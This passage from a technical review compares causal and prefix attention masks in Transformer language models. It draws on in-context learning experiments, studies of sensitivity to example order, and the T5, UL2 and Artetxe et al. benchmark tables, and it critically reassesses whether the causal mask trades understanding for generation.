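Fitting the newest item exactly can be desirable when a memory has to replace outdated entries, whereas noisy examples should be averaged. Zou, Ren and Liu (2026), in *Kaczmarz Linear Attention*, build the same step into a language model that keeps a fixed-size memory instead of attending to all earlier tokens. They derive the step as the smallest change to the memory that makes it return the newest value exactly, then add learned factors that weaken the step and let old contents fade. With 0.4 billion parameters, their model reached a perplexity of 8.09, against 8.50 for the design it modifies.

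### What the synthetic experiments found

Ding and colleagues ran the hand-built network on prompts with 40 examples, 16-dimensional inputs and labels without noise. The prefix network's error on new queries kept shrinking with each layer, while the causal network's error stayed above 0.1. They also computed the error the causal network would reach with infinitely many layers, for prompts of up to 300 examples. With inputs centered on zero, this error approached zero as examples were added, but it took more than 100 examples to fall below 0.01. It fell more slowly with inputs centered away from zero, presumably because such inputs point in similar directions, so each example corrects little of the error that the others leave.

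They then trained ordinary softmax Transformers on the same kind of problem, with 24 layers and 64,000 training prompts. The mean squared error on linear regression was 0.0025 with the prefix mask and 0.016 with the causal mask. On a nonlinear version of the task, the errors were 0.00009 with the prefix mask and 0.0029 with the causal mask. On three-class classification, the error rates were 27.6% and 32.1%, respectively. The prefix mask also did better when all 24 layers shared the same weights, which makes the network more like the one in the proof.

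Does the trained causal model follow the rule from the proof? The rule's expected error is easy to calculate for this task. Before any examples it is 16/3, or about 5.3, and each example then removes on average a sixteenth of what is left. Ding and colleagues tested their trained models with different numbers of examples, so the two can be compared:

| Examples in the prompt | Online rule (calculated) | Causal, shared layers | Causal, separate layers | Prefix, separate layers |
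|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 1.12 | 0.97 |
| 24 | 1.13 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.040 | 0.0095 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |

The causal model with shared layers has an error within about a factor of two of the online rule's. The ordinary causal model, with separate layers, has about a twenty-fifth of the rule's error at 40 examples, so it must have learned a better method. The prefix model isn't doing least squares, which would recover all 16 weights from 16 noise-free examples and make no error.

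The results for shared layers also depend on an additional training loss that pushed the output at every example toward zero, as in the proof. In a causal model, this loss in effect fits each example without regard to later ones, which is the behavior that causes the higher error. Without the additional loss, the causal error fell from 0.19 to 0.050, while the prefix error changed only from 0.0086 to 0.0067.

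Part of the remaining gap may come from limited training data. When Ding and colleagues shuffled the examples within each prompt during training, the causal model's classification error fell from 32.1% to 26.2%, nearly matching the prefix model's 26.1%. On linear regression, the causal model's error fell to 0.011, still about four times the prefix model's. Prefix models also needed fewer training prompts to begin generalizing. For these small networks, the causal mask seems to make the task harder to learn, which is a weaker claim than the theorem but perhaps a more useful one.

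### Language models with examples in the prompt

The existing T5 models are encoder-decoders, so Ding and colleagues pretrained single-stack versions from scratch at three sizes, with one prefix-mask model and one causal-mask model at each size. They then fine-tuned each model on a large collection of instruction tasks, keeping its pretraining mask. They also fine-tuned each of Google's existing PaLM 2 models, which had been pretrained on a mix of objectives, once with each mask. They tested the models on MMLU with five examples in the prompt, and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with three.

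| Model | MMLU, prefix (%) | MMLU, causal (%) | BBH, prefix (%) | BBH, causal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | 28.8 | 28.0 | 27.4 | 24.8 |
| T5 Large | 32.0 | 26.9 | 32.2 | 29.8 |
| T5 XL | 39.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| PaLM 2 Gecko | 46.6 | 43.3 | – | – |
| PaLM 2 Otter | 64.8 | 61.0 | – | – |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.4 | 78.0 | – | – |

The models with the prefix mask scored higher in every comparison, by as much as nine points on MMLU for the largest T5 model. But the theorem is a doubtful explanation for the T5 results. All of these models learned by span corruption, and Wang and colleagues had already found that causal decoders pretrained by denoising do badly. The causal T5 models were thus poor representatives of causal LMs, which normally learn by next-token prediction. On MMLU, the Base and Large versions scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Ding and colleagues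 also give no scores for the same models without examples in the prompt, so the prefix models may simply have been better at reading questions.

The PaLM 2 comparison is fairer, because both versions of each model start from the same pretraining. The gap is between three and four points and does not grow with model size. Ding and colleagues call these models "a relatively fair starting point" but do not give the proportions of the objectives in the mixture, so the models may have been trained more with one mask than the other. In a footnote, they limit their claim to models pretrained with both masks, which tended to do better with the prefix mask. They do not claim that this would hold for a model pretrained only as a causal LM, which is the kind most people use.

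Ding and colleagues tested PaLI-X, a 55-billion-parameter model for images and text, on captioning a photograph after seeing other photographs with captions. PaLI-X is an encoder-decoder, so they could apply either mask to the text of the examples by putting it in the encoder or the decoder. They fine-tuned a version for each mask on prompts with four examples and scored the captions by CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people.

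| Where the example text goes, and the mask | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, fully visible | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Encoder, causal between examples but not within them | 104.8 | 106.0 |
| Encoder, causal throughout | 102.3 | 104.9 |
| Decoder, prefix | 103.9 | 104.2 |
| Decoder, causal | 102.4 | 92.9 |

The proof represents each example as a single token, so it corresponds to a mask that is causal only between examples. With four examples, that restriction accounts for 1.9 of the 4.4 points that the encoder loses under a fully causal mask. The other 2.5 points come from causal masking within each example, which the theorem does not cover.

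The encoder had used full visibility in pretraining, which favors the fully visible mask. The decoder had been causal in pretraining, but it still did better after fine-tuning with a prefix mask. The prefix mask's large lead at eight examples is less informative than its 1.5-point lead at four, because the eight-example prompts were longer than those used in fine-tuning. Captioning is also a generation task, so the prefix decoder should have lost here if a visible prefix harmed generation, as premise 3 of the trade-off requires.

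### Other weights, other algorithms

The theorem proves that one choice of model weights gives least squares under the prefix mask but not under the causal mask. It leaves open whether different weights would work under the causal mask. For the two-point example, they clearly could. With one-dimensional inputs, the least-squares coefficient is Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ². Each term of these sums depends on a single example, and the query attends to every example under either mask, so the query position can collect both sums in one layer. A later feed-forward layer can then approximate the division, which in the two-point example is 2/2 = 1 in either order. With d-dimensional inputs, the query position would have to collect a d × d matrix and solve a system of equations. This takes more width and depth, but the examples still don't need to attend to each other.

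Attention can also carry out algorithms other than gradient descent. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) gives weights with which two layers of linear attention fit a straight line by the exact least-squares formula. The Transformer's normalization step does the division. Training with a penalty on large weights led a network to the same method. The examples in Hagiwara's network can all attend to one another, so this work does not settle the causal case.

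Training can also improve on the hand-built causal weights. Sander and Peyré further trained a six-layer version of their construction. Once a sequence had about 20 vectors, the trained network predicted the next one more accurately than the untrained construction would with infinitely many layers.

The best evidence against reading the theorem as a general result comes from *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Oermann and Cho, 2026). They trained a small GPT-2 with a fully causal mask on regression problems with 8-dimensional inputs. Each prompt contained 20 background datasets of 50 points, from which the model could infer what kinds of weights to expect, followed by the examples of the target task. On linear problems with noisy labels, the model's predictions almost matched those of exact Bayesian inference, the best possible method for this task, as long as the test problems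 resembled the training problems. A model that fitted the newest example exactly would also have fitted its noise, and its predictions would have been visibly wrong.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of order on a related task with yes-or-no labels. They measured differences in predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. The model's predictions differed from the Bayesian optimum by 0.005. Shuffling the datasets, or the points within them, changed the predictions by only 0.0001 to 0.0002. A causal Transformer can therefore learn to make predictions that barely depend on order when its training rewards doing so.

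Preventing a model's predictions from depending on the order of earlier observations does not necessarily improve them. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) examined masks that do this in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*. In their synthetic tests, these masks required more computation than an ordinary causal mask and gave worse predictions. Their models had to generate long runs of further observations rather than answer one query, so the result doesn't directly contradict Ding and colleagues. But it weakens the case for choosing a mask based on the symmetry of the task.

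### Sensitivity to the order of examples

Large language models are sensitive to the order of their examples, as the theorem suggests. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, using ten sets of examples per dataset and ten orders of each set. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points when the order changed and 2.25 points when the set changed. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered more than the choice of examples, with 2.34 points against 1.98. In most of the model families, larger models were less sensitive to order. The best order for one set of math problems was no better than a random order on another.

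Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, tried to link this sensitivity to the mask. They put ten examples before each question, in 20 orders, and took a majority vote over the answers. Of the questions that the vote got right, they counted those that at least one order got wrong. On SST-5, which asks for the sentiment of a film review on a five-point scale, the share was 58.4% for a causal Llama model with 13 billion parameters and 6.7% for Flan-T5-XXL. On MMLU, it was 18% to 25% for the causal models and 10% to 11% for the three models with a fully visible input.

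Xiang and colleagues also got results that fit the mask explanation well when they moved an example to different positions in the prompt and compared the final vectors of one of its tokens. In Flan-T5-XL, the similarity was usually above 0.90 wherever the example was. In a causal Llama model, it fell as low as 0.553, and the vector differed most when the example came first and could not attend to any of the others.

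This is a weak comparison of masks, though. The Flan-T5 models are encoder-decoders trained on different data and with different objectives from Llama, and extensive instruction tuning may have taught them to answer without much use of the examples, which would also make them less sensitive to the examples' order. Stability also doesn't imply accuracy, since Flan-T5-XXL was the most stable model on SST-5 but the least accurate, with 36.4% against 48.3% for the Llama model.

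Order still affects a model with full visibility, because the model receives each token's position. Yongqiang Chen, Binghui Xie and colleagues found in *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023) that Transformers learned linear regression more robustly when all examples had the same position encoding. An ordinary prefix LM gives the examples different encodings, which may be why the Flan models in the comparison by Xiang and colleagues still changed some of their answers.

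*The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) shows that a causal network consisting only of attention layers can't sort its examples into a standard order before using them. Undoing a shuffle means moving at least one item from a later position to an earlier one, and the mask forbids that. But a model can become insensitive to order without sorting, for example by adding up the examples' contributions at the query.

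Training can also make models less sensitive to the order of examples while leaving the causal mask in place. Xiang and colleagues achieved this by fine-tuning causal models to make an example's vectors resemble those it gets in the last position. *PEARL* (2025) uses a second network to search for the most harmful order of the examples while the language model learns to withstand it. Gains reached 40% on prompts with more examples than the training prompts contained.

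## Putting understanding and generation in one text-to-text format

Apart from the photo captions, the evidence so far comes from tasks with short answers. Testing premise 3, that a visible prefix reduces generation ability, requires comparing models that have different masks but are trained on the same data and tested on both understanding and generation. Raffel and colleagues made such a comparison in 2019, as part of a survey of training methods that led to T5, Google's "Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer".

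### Labels written as words

BERT needs a small extra output layer for each classification task. Raffel and colleagues wanted a single model, loss and decoding procedure for everything, so they turned every task into text in, text out. Each input starts with a few words that name the task. For the single-stack models, they joined input and output with the word "target:", which gives training texts like this one:

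*translate English to German: That is good. target: Das ist gut.*

To test the model, they supplied the text up to "target:" and let the model write the rest, one token at a time.

Classification works the same way. In the MNLI example, the input begins "mnli premise: I hate pigeons." and continues with the hypothesis about animosity. After "target:", the model should write "entailment". It could instead write something that is not a label, such as "hamburger", which Raffel and colleagues would have counted as wrong, but they never saw a trained model do this. For the numerical task STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are on a scale from 1 to 5, they rounded the human ratings to the nearest 0.2 and had the model write out a number such as "2.6". On SQuAD, BERT marks the answer in the passage, while their models write it out.

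In this format, a prefix LM closely resembles BERT. BERT adds a special classification token to the input and computes the label from the final vector at that token. In the prefix LM, the whole MNLI input up to "target:" is fully visible, and the label is computed from the final vector at "target:". BERT's classifier is an extra layer that chooses among three labels, while the prefix LM's ordinary output layer gives a probability to each of about 32,000 vocabulary entries. During fine-tuning, the prefix LM learns that only three answers are ever right when the input starts with "mnli".

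A causal LM receives the same text and predicts the label from the same position, so classification becomes generation with a one-word output for both designs. Understanding and generation tasks then differ only in output length and scoring, so a gap between two models can't come from differently built output layers.

### Matching parameters and computation

An encoder-decoder can match a single stack in parameters or in computation, but not both. Suppose a task has 300 input tokens and 100 output tokens. In an encoder-decoder with 12 layers in each stack, the input passes through the encoder and the output through the decoder, so the layers process 12 × 300 + 12 × 100 = 4,800 vectors. A single stack of 12 layers also processes 12 × 400 = 4,800 vectors, but it has 12 layers of parameters where the encoder-decoder has 24. A single stack of 24 layers would have as many parameters as the encoder-decoder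 but would process 9,600 vectors.

The match is only approximate. The decoder's extra attention step adds parameters (about 10% of the total), and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. But Raffel and colleagues found that training steps took almost the same time for the encoder-decoder as for a single stack with half as many layers.

They compared five configurations. P is the number of parameters in one 12-layer stack the size of the smaller BERT, about 110 million, and M is the computation that stack needs to process one input-output pair.

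| Configuration | Layers | Parameters | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 12 + 12 | 2P | M |
| Encoder-decoder with shared parameters | 12 + 12 | P | M |
| Encoder-decoder of half the depth | 6 + 6 | P | M/2 |
| Causal LM | 12 | P | M |
| Prefix LM | 12 | P | M |

Researchers still disagree about how to match an encoder-decoder with a single stack. In *UL2*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) matched computation, which gave the encoder-decoder 335 million parameters and the single stack 167 million, and they warned that this may slightly favor the encoder-decoder. Zhang and colleagues (2025) called the doubling "arguably unfair" and instead trained both designs at five sizes, from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The causal LM predicted text better at equal parameter counts but needed about twice the computation to train. When computation was equal, the two designs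 performed nearly the same. Causal and prefix LMs match in both parameters and computation, so this disagreement doesn't affect the comparison between them.

### Scores after fine-tuning

Raffel and colleagues pretrained every model on about 34 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and then fine-tuned it for 262,144 steps on each task. They used two kinds of pretraining objective. Under "language modeling", the causal LM learned to predict the next token, and the prefix LM learned the prefix objective with a random split. Under "denoising", both learned to restore missing spans.

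GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of understanding tasks, and their scores are averages over those tasks. The SQuAD score is the percentage of answers that match a reference exactly. ROUGE-2 counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, and BLEU measures a similar overlap for translations.

| Test | Causal, language modeling | Prefix, language modeling | Causal, denoising | Prefix, denoising |
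|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 73.78 | 79.68 | 74.70 | 81.82 |
| SQuAD | 53.81 | 76.87 | 61.14 | 78.94 |
| SuperGLUE | 56.51 | 64.86 | 55.02 | 68.11 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries (ROUGE-2) | 17.54 | 17.84 | 17.93 | 18.61 |
| English–German (BLEU) | 25.23 | 26.28 | 25.09 | 26.43 |
| English–French (BLEU) | 34.31 | 37.51 | 35.28 | 37.98 |
| English–Romanian (BLEU) | 25.38 | 26.76 | 25.86 | 27.39 |

The prefix LM scored higher in all 14 comparisons, including the generation tasks in the last four rows. If the causal design traded understanding for generation, the causal LM should have scored higher on those tasks. In this experiment, the prefix LM's advantage varies in size, but there is no trade-off.

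The gap between the masks under language modeling is 23 points on SQuAD and 0.3 on summaries, but these figures aren't directly comparable, because ROUGE and BLEU scores move much less than accuracy does. It is better to compare the gap on each test with how much pretraining helps there. Raffel and colleagues also trained their standard encoder-decoder without pretraining, and found that pretraining added 30.6 points on SQuAD, 18.3 on SuperGLUE, 17.1 on GLUE, 1.6 on summaries and 1.1 on English–German translation. The gap between the masks equals 75% of this gain on SQuAD, 46% on SuperGLUE, 35% on GLUE, 18% on summaries and 94% on English–German. By this measure, the mask mattered little for summaries and a great deal for translation, although both are generation tasks, so its effect doesn't follow the division between understanding and generation.

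The 0.30-point gap on summaries may not be real. An encoder-decoder pretrained with the prefix objective appears twice in Raffel and colleagues' results, apparently with the same setup, and its two scores, 18.59 and 18.94, differ by more than the masks do. The gap would be clear if judged by the standard deviation of only 0.065 that they found on this test after training the standard encoder-decoder ten times. The gap of 0.68 under denoising is more convincing, and the translation gaps all exceed the roughly 0.6 points by which the duplicate runs differed on translation.

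Under language modeling, the gap also varied between understanding tasks. On classifying a sentence's sentiment, the causal LM scored 89.79 and the prefix LM 92.09. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they scored 56.74 and 66.30. WiC tests the "bank" problem almost directly, and the causal LM was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The causal LM did better on COPA, where the model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event, scoring 64 to the prefix LM's 57. This reversal is probably noise, because COPA is a small dataset with a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs, and the prefix LM was ahead by 60 to 58 under denoising.

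### Doubts about the causal baseline

The mask alone may not explain why the causal LM did so badly on some tests. It scored 53.81 on SQuAD, only 3.5 points above the encoder-decoder that had no pretraining. That encoder-decoder had twice the parameters, but pretraining should still have produced a larger gap. Devlin and colleagues' left-to-right version of BERT, a model of similar size, was about ten points behind its bidirectional counterpart on SQuAD by F1, a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. By the same measure, Raffel and colleagues' causal LM scored 64.55 and their prefix LM 85.39, a gap about twice as large.

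The fine-tuning loss is one possible cause. Raffel and colleagues describe training the causal LM to predict every token of the joined input and output. If they did the same in fine-tuning, the model had to learn to predict the passage and the question as well as the answer. A SQuAD passage often has more than a hundred tokens and its answer only a few, so most of the loss would have come from text the model doesn't have to write in the test. The prefix LM learned to predict only the output.

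Zhang, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Scaling and Transfer of Language Model Architectures for Machine Translation*, measured how much this can matter. They trained models with about 412 million parameters from scratch to translate between English and many other languages. Two of the models were causal LMs, one with a loss on both the source sentence and its translation, and one with a loss on the translation only. The table gives the average difference in BLEU from an encoder-decoder of the same size.

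| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix LM, loss on the translation | −0.41 | −0.70 |
| Causal LM, loss on the translation | −0.93 | −1.69 |
| Causal LM, loss on source and translation | −7.47 | −8.38 |

Between the first and last rows, the causal LM's deficit is about seven points. When both models learn from the same tokens, the mask accounts for only 0.5 points from English and 1.0 into English. The rest comes from the loss on the source, which Zhang and Ghorbani's team suggest takes up part of the model's capacity. In their experiments on single language pairs, the differences between architectures shrank as the models grew, but the causal LM with the source loss stayed clearly behind.

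The loss on the input is therefore a plausible explanation for part of Raffel and colleagues' gap, but it doesn't fit all of their results. The articles in CNN/Daily Mail are much longer than the summaries, so it should have hurt performance badly there, but the gap on summaries was the smallest of all. Their translation gaps, at one to three points, are also well below seven. Pretraining may have reduced the effect, since a pretrained causal LM can already predict English, but nobody seems to have tested this.

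The order of the input may also have affected the SQuAD results. Raffel and colleagues put the question before the passage, and Ok and Lee later found that causal models lose many points in that order, while models with a fully visible input lose few. However, Ok and Lee's models were not fine-tuned on this unusual order, and a quarter of a million steps of fine-tuning might remove most of the problem.

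The prefix mask keeps some of its advantage in translation after the source loss is removed. But *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023) reports that causal modeling suited translation better than prefix modeling when large language models were fine-tuned with a loss on the translation only. Those models had been pretrained with a causal mask, so using a prefix mask would have meant switching masks partway through training, whereas Raffel's and Ghorbani's teams used one mask from the start.

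### A second comparison, with almost no gap

Three years after the T5 comparison, Tay and colleagues trained a causal LM and a prefix LM as baselines for a model that learns from a mixture of objectives. They trained both 167-million-parameter models on about 32 billion tokens of C4, using the next-token objective for the causal LM and the prefix objective for the prefix LM. They tested the models on SuperGLUE and three generation tasks: summarizing news articles (XSum), writing replies in a dialogue (SGD) and describing the contents of a table (ToTTo). They ran each test after fine-tuning and "one-shot", with a single worked example in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

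| Test | Causal, fine-tuned | Prefix, fine-tuned | Causal, one-shot | Prefix, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 62.24 | 62.44 | 39.22 | 42.54 |
| XSum | 28.18 | 28.21 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| SGD | 55.44 | 55.55 | 1.40 | 3.70 |
| ToTTo | 59.40 | 59.52 | 0.20 | 6.40 |

After fine-tuning, the prefix LM leads in every comparison, but by at most 0.2 points. Raffel and colleagues' standard deviation for SuperGLUE was about 0.4, so a lead of this size on SuperGLUE is not meaningful. With one example, the prefix LM leads on SuperGLUE by 3.3 points. The one-shot generation scores are so low that both models were essentially failing.

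The causal LM's apparent win on one-shot XSum is probably a misprint. Tay and colleagues also give every result as a percentage change from a baseline, and there the prefix LM beats the causal LM on this test by 74%. Those percentages imply a causal LM score of about 0.62, not the printed 1.16. The decoder trained by span corruption, two rows down, also scores 1.16, so someone may have copied its score into the wrong row. Either way, none of these tasks gives good evidence that the causal mask helps generation.

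Tay and colleagues concluded that the causal setup was the worst they tried and recommended training with at least a prefix objective whenever possible. Their fine-tuned scores hardly support such firm advice, and the one-shot scores support it mainly on SuperGLUE.

The SuperGLUE gap was more than eight points in one study but close to zero in the other. Setting the scores of comparable models side by side helps explain why.

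| Model and objective | SuperGLUE, Raffel and colleagues | SuperGLUE, Tay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder, denoising | 71.36 | 72.00 |
| Encoder-decoder, prefix objective | 64.29 | 69.30 |
| Prefix LM, denoising | 68.11 | 67.67 |
| Prefix LM, prefix objective | 64.86 | 62.44 |
| Causal LM, next-token objective | 56.51 | 62.24 |

The denoising models' scores differ by at most a point between the two studies, so the teams' test procedures can't be very different. The gap between the causal and prefix LMs closed because the causal LM scored 5.7 points higher in the later study and the prefix LM scored 2.4 points lower. The prefix LM's drop is perhaps stranger, since the encoder-decoder trained with the same objective gained five points.

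Several obvious explanations don't account for the difference. The training data and the number of tokens were nearly the same. Tay and colleagues used somewhat larger models and a newer kind of feed-forward layer, but they did so for both masks. They also kept the causal mask on the causal LM throughout, so it didn't catch up by switching to a prefix mask for fine-tuning. If they computed its fine-tuning loss on the output alone and Raffel and colleagues did not, that would explain the causal LM's higher score but not the prefix LM's lower one. Neither paper explains the difference, and without repeated runs of both models it may stay unexplained.

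The near-tie does not hold for all fine-tuned models either. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned causal LMs with up to 8 billion parameters on a large set of instruction tasks, and making the input fully visible during fine-tuning improved the results substantially.

### Writing without a given input

In both studies' generation tasks, the input largely determines the output. A translation has to follow its source sentence, and a summary has to follow its article. A model that processes its input better can therefore be expected to produce better output, so these tasks were unlikely to reveal a disadvantage of the visible prefix. A ten-word request for a short story gives the model very little text to process in both directions. The text-to-text format can express such a request, but the 2019 benchmarks contained nothing like it.

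The automatic scores are also a weak measure of writing. Raffel and colleagues acknowledge that a higher ROUGE score doesn't necessarily mean a more coherent summary, and that systems that only copy sentences from the article do well on CNN/Daily Mail. The results are also dated. The compared models had about 110 million parameters. The largest T5 model in the same paper was a hundred times that size and already scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, against 89.8 for people. Raffel and colleagues tested the architectures only after fine-tuning on each task, and Wang and colleagues later found that the ranking can change when models work from a prompt alone.

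Tay and colleagues' measure of open-ended text prediction is the only result in these two studies that clearly favors the causal LM. On web text held out from training, the causal LM's average log-likelihood per token was −2.35, against −2.54 for the prefix LM, where values closer to zero are better. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 10.5 and 12.7. This is the only support either comparison offers for premise 3, and a model that predicts web text better may not write better text.

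But the prefix LM also had fewer supervised tokens, so the mask may not be the cause. Google Research's blog post on the same project, *UL2 20B*, lists this difference under "example efficiency". With a random split, the loss leaves out about half of the tokens, mostly early ones. A token a tenth of the way into the text counts toward the loss only if the split comes before it, which happens in about one text in ten, while a token near the end counts almost every time. A prefix LM is therefore trained least on the openings of texts, where open-ended generation has to start.

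How much this hurts performance depends on how much text the test supplies as a prefix. When Zhang and colleagues compared their causal LMs with encoder-decoders trained with the prefix objective, they normally gave both the first 1,024 tokens of a text and measured perplexity on the next 1,024. When they cut the prefix to a single token, the encoder-decoders became much worse at predicting short texts. They attributed this to the encoder having almost no input to process. The drop in performance became much smaller as the models grew.

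## Separating the mask from the training objective

In the comparison by Tay and colleagues, the causal LM predicted web text better than the prefix LM, but it also had about twice as many supervised tokens, so the visible prefix may not have contributed to the difference. Premise 3 requires that the prefix itself cause the harm, and premise 4 requires that the training objective not cause it, so a test of either premise has to separate the two effects. This is difficult because changing the mask usually forces a change in the loss.

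### Counting supervised tokens

Wang and colleagues trained their models on sequences of 626 tokens. Under the next-token objective, all 626 tokens count toward the loss. The prefix objective splits each sequence at random, and only the tokens after the prefix count. The team paired the sequences so that if one had a prefix of 200 tokens, the other had a prefix of 426. Half the tokens in each pair therefore count toward the loss.

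Span corruption removes 15% of a text in spans of about three tokens and leaves one placeholder per span. A text of 569 tokens loses about 85 of them in 28 or 29 spans, and the remaining tokens and placeholders make an input of 512. The target is about 114 tokens long and consists of the placeholders, each followed by the tokens it replaced. Input and target together fill the 626 positions, but only the target contributes to the loss.

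| Objective | Supervised tokens per 626 | Share | In a run of 168 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 626 | 100% | 168 billion |
| Prefix, random split | 313 on average | 50% | 84 billion |
| Span corruption | about 114 | 18% | about 31 billion |

All three objectives need about the same computation in a single-stack model, because the network processes every token whether or not it has a loss. Later tokens attend to a token without a loss, so their losses still help train how the network processes it. Halving the number of tokens with a loss should therefore do less harm than halving the training text.

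Adding a loss on the prefix would not help, because its tokens can see their own targets. In "bank of the river", an attention head that always looks one position to the right could copy "of" at "bank", and the network would learn nothing about English. Only the last prefix token cannot see its target, since "river" has to predict "das", which is outside the prefix. *PaliGemma* (2024), which describes an image and text model with a prefix mask, notes that a loss on the prefix tokens becomes possible once they have a causal mask.

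### Bidirectional attention and bidirectional context

In *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, Artetxe et al. (2022) separated two properties that people often conflate when they call BERT "bidirectional". A model has *bidirectional attention* if the tokens in some block can all attend to one another. It has *bidirectional context* if it predicts a token from the text on both sides of it. BERT has both properties and GPT has neither. A prefix LM has bidirectional attention inside its prefix but predicts each token only from earlier ones.

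A model with a causal mask can still use context from both sides of a missing word. For example, "sold" can be removed from "Maria sold the house" and a placeholder, labeled with position 2, added at the end of the sequence. The network then processes "Maria", "the", "house" and the placeholder in that order. The placeholder can attend to the words on both sides of the gap, but "Maria" still can't attend to "house".

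Artetxe and colleagues, who worked at Meta, built a training procedure with three settings:

- the number of tokens to hide and move to the end of the text;
- the length of the fully visible prefix, with the same mask rule as in a prefix LM;
- the number of tokens, counted from the end, that carry a loss.

At a placeholder, the model predicts the hidden token. At any other supervised position, it predicts the next one. The settings never put a loss on a token that the network could copy. From them, Artetxe and colleagues made six kinds of model, and the settings imply how many supervised tokens each one gets:

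| Model | Hidden tokens | Visible prefix | Supervised tokens (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal LM | none | none | 100% |
| Prefix LM | none | random length | 55% |
| Causal denoising model | 15% | none | 15% |
| Fully visible denoising model | 15% | whole text | 15% |
| Causal hybrid | 15% | none | 100% |
| Prefix hybrid | 15% | random length | 56% |

The prefix LM gets slightly more than half because Artetxe and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction for one text in ten, as they also did for the hybrids. The fully visible denoising model is close to BERT. The hybrids learn to fill gaps and predict the next token at the same time.

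The study trained 24 models with 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens of books, news and web text. But it trained the prefix LM and the causal denoising model only at the two smallest sizes, 125 and 355 million parameters, so it provides no direct evidence about a large prefix LM.

### Predicting text

Artetxe and colleagues measured perplexity on whole documents and on the last fifth of each document, given the rest. For the prefix LM, they could make the first four-fifths fully visible or keep the causal mask during the test. They also ran zero-shot tests on six multiple-choice datasets, taking the option with the best score as the model's answer.

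| Test | Causal LM, 125M | Prefix LM, 125M | Causal LM, 355M | Prefix LM, 355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, whole document | 22.23 | 22.75 | 17.49 | 18.06 |
| Perplexity, last fifth, causal mask | 19.99 | 20.29 | 15.67 | 16.05 |
| Perplexity, last fifth, visible prefix | – | 20.16 | – | 15.88 |
| Zero-shot accuracy (%) | 52.3 | 52.3 | 57.7 | 57.1 |

The whole-document test slightly disadvantages the prefix LM, which rarely had to predict the opening of a text in training. Predicting the last fifth matches its training task, but it was still slightly worse than the causal LM there. Artetxe and colleagues attribute this to the prefix LM having fewer supervised tokens.

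The two middle rows offer some support for this explanation, because they show the same trained network under two masks. Making the prefix visible lowered perplexity at both sizes and closed a little under half of the gap to the causal LM. Making only part of the prefix visible gave results in between. The visible prefix therefore helps at prediction time, and the deficit must arise during training. However, this network had mostly trained with a visible prefix, so the causal mask may have put it at a disadvantage.

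The deficit is also small. Judging from how perplexity falls with model size in the same study, a prefix LM with 355 million parameters would need to be perhaps 15 to 20% larger to match the causal LM on whole documents, and 6 to 8% larger to match it on the last fifth of each document.

The zero-shot scores are even less informative about the mask. Artetxe and colleagues ran these tests with a causal mask for every model, so the prefix LM could not attend bidirectionally within the prefix. The scores can show that its training left it slightly weaker under a causal mask, but not that it would be weaker with its intended prefix mask.

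The two hybrids, which Artetxe and colleagues trained at all five sizes, hint at how a larger prefix LM would perform. On whole documents, the prefix hybrid's perplexity was 2.8% higher than the causal hybrid's at 125 million parameters, and the gap widened with each increase in size, reaching 6.9% at 6.7 billion. On the last fifth, with the prefix visible, the gap grew from 1.3% to 5.0%. The prefix mask isn't necessarily the cause, because fewer supervised tokens would produce the same pattern. With 100 billion training tokens, the smallest model had 800 tokens per parameter, so losing some would hurt it less than the largest, which had only 15. Artetxe and colleagues also suspect that the different skills interfere with each other in training, and their experiments can't rule that out.

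### Fine-tuning on understanding tasks

Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model on six GLUE tasks, once with a causal mask and once with full visibility. They added a special token at the end of the input and a new output layer that computes the label from that token. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Pretrained model | 125M, causal | 125M, visible | 355M, causal | 355M, visible | 6.7B, causal | 6.7B, visible |
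|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal LM | 83.6 | 75.9 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 88.6 | 80.3 |
| Prefix LM | 84.2 | 83.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 | – | – |
| Causal denoising | 82.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 85.1 | – | – |
| Fully visible denoising | 79.6 | 84.4 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 82.6 | 91.0 |
| Causal hybrid | 83.5 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 82.5 | 88.8 | 84.7 |
| Prefix hybrid | 83.6 | 84.8 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 90.3 |

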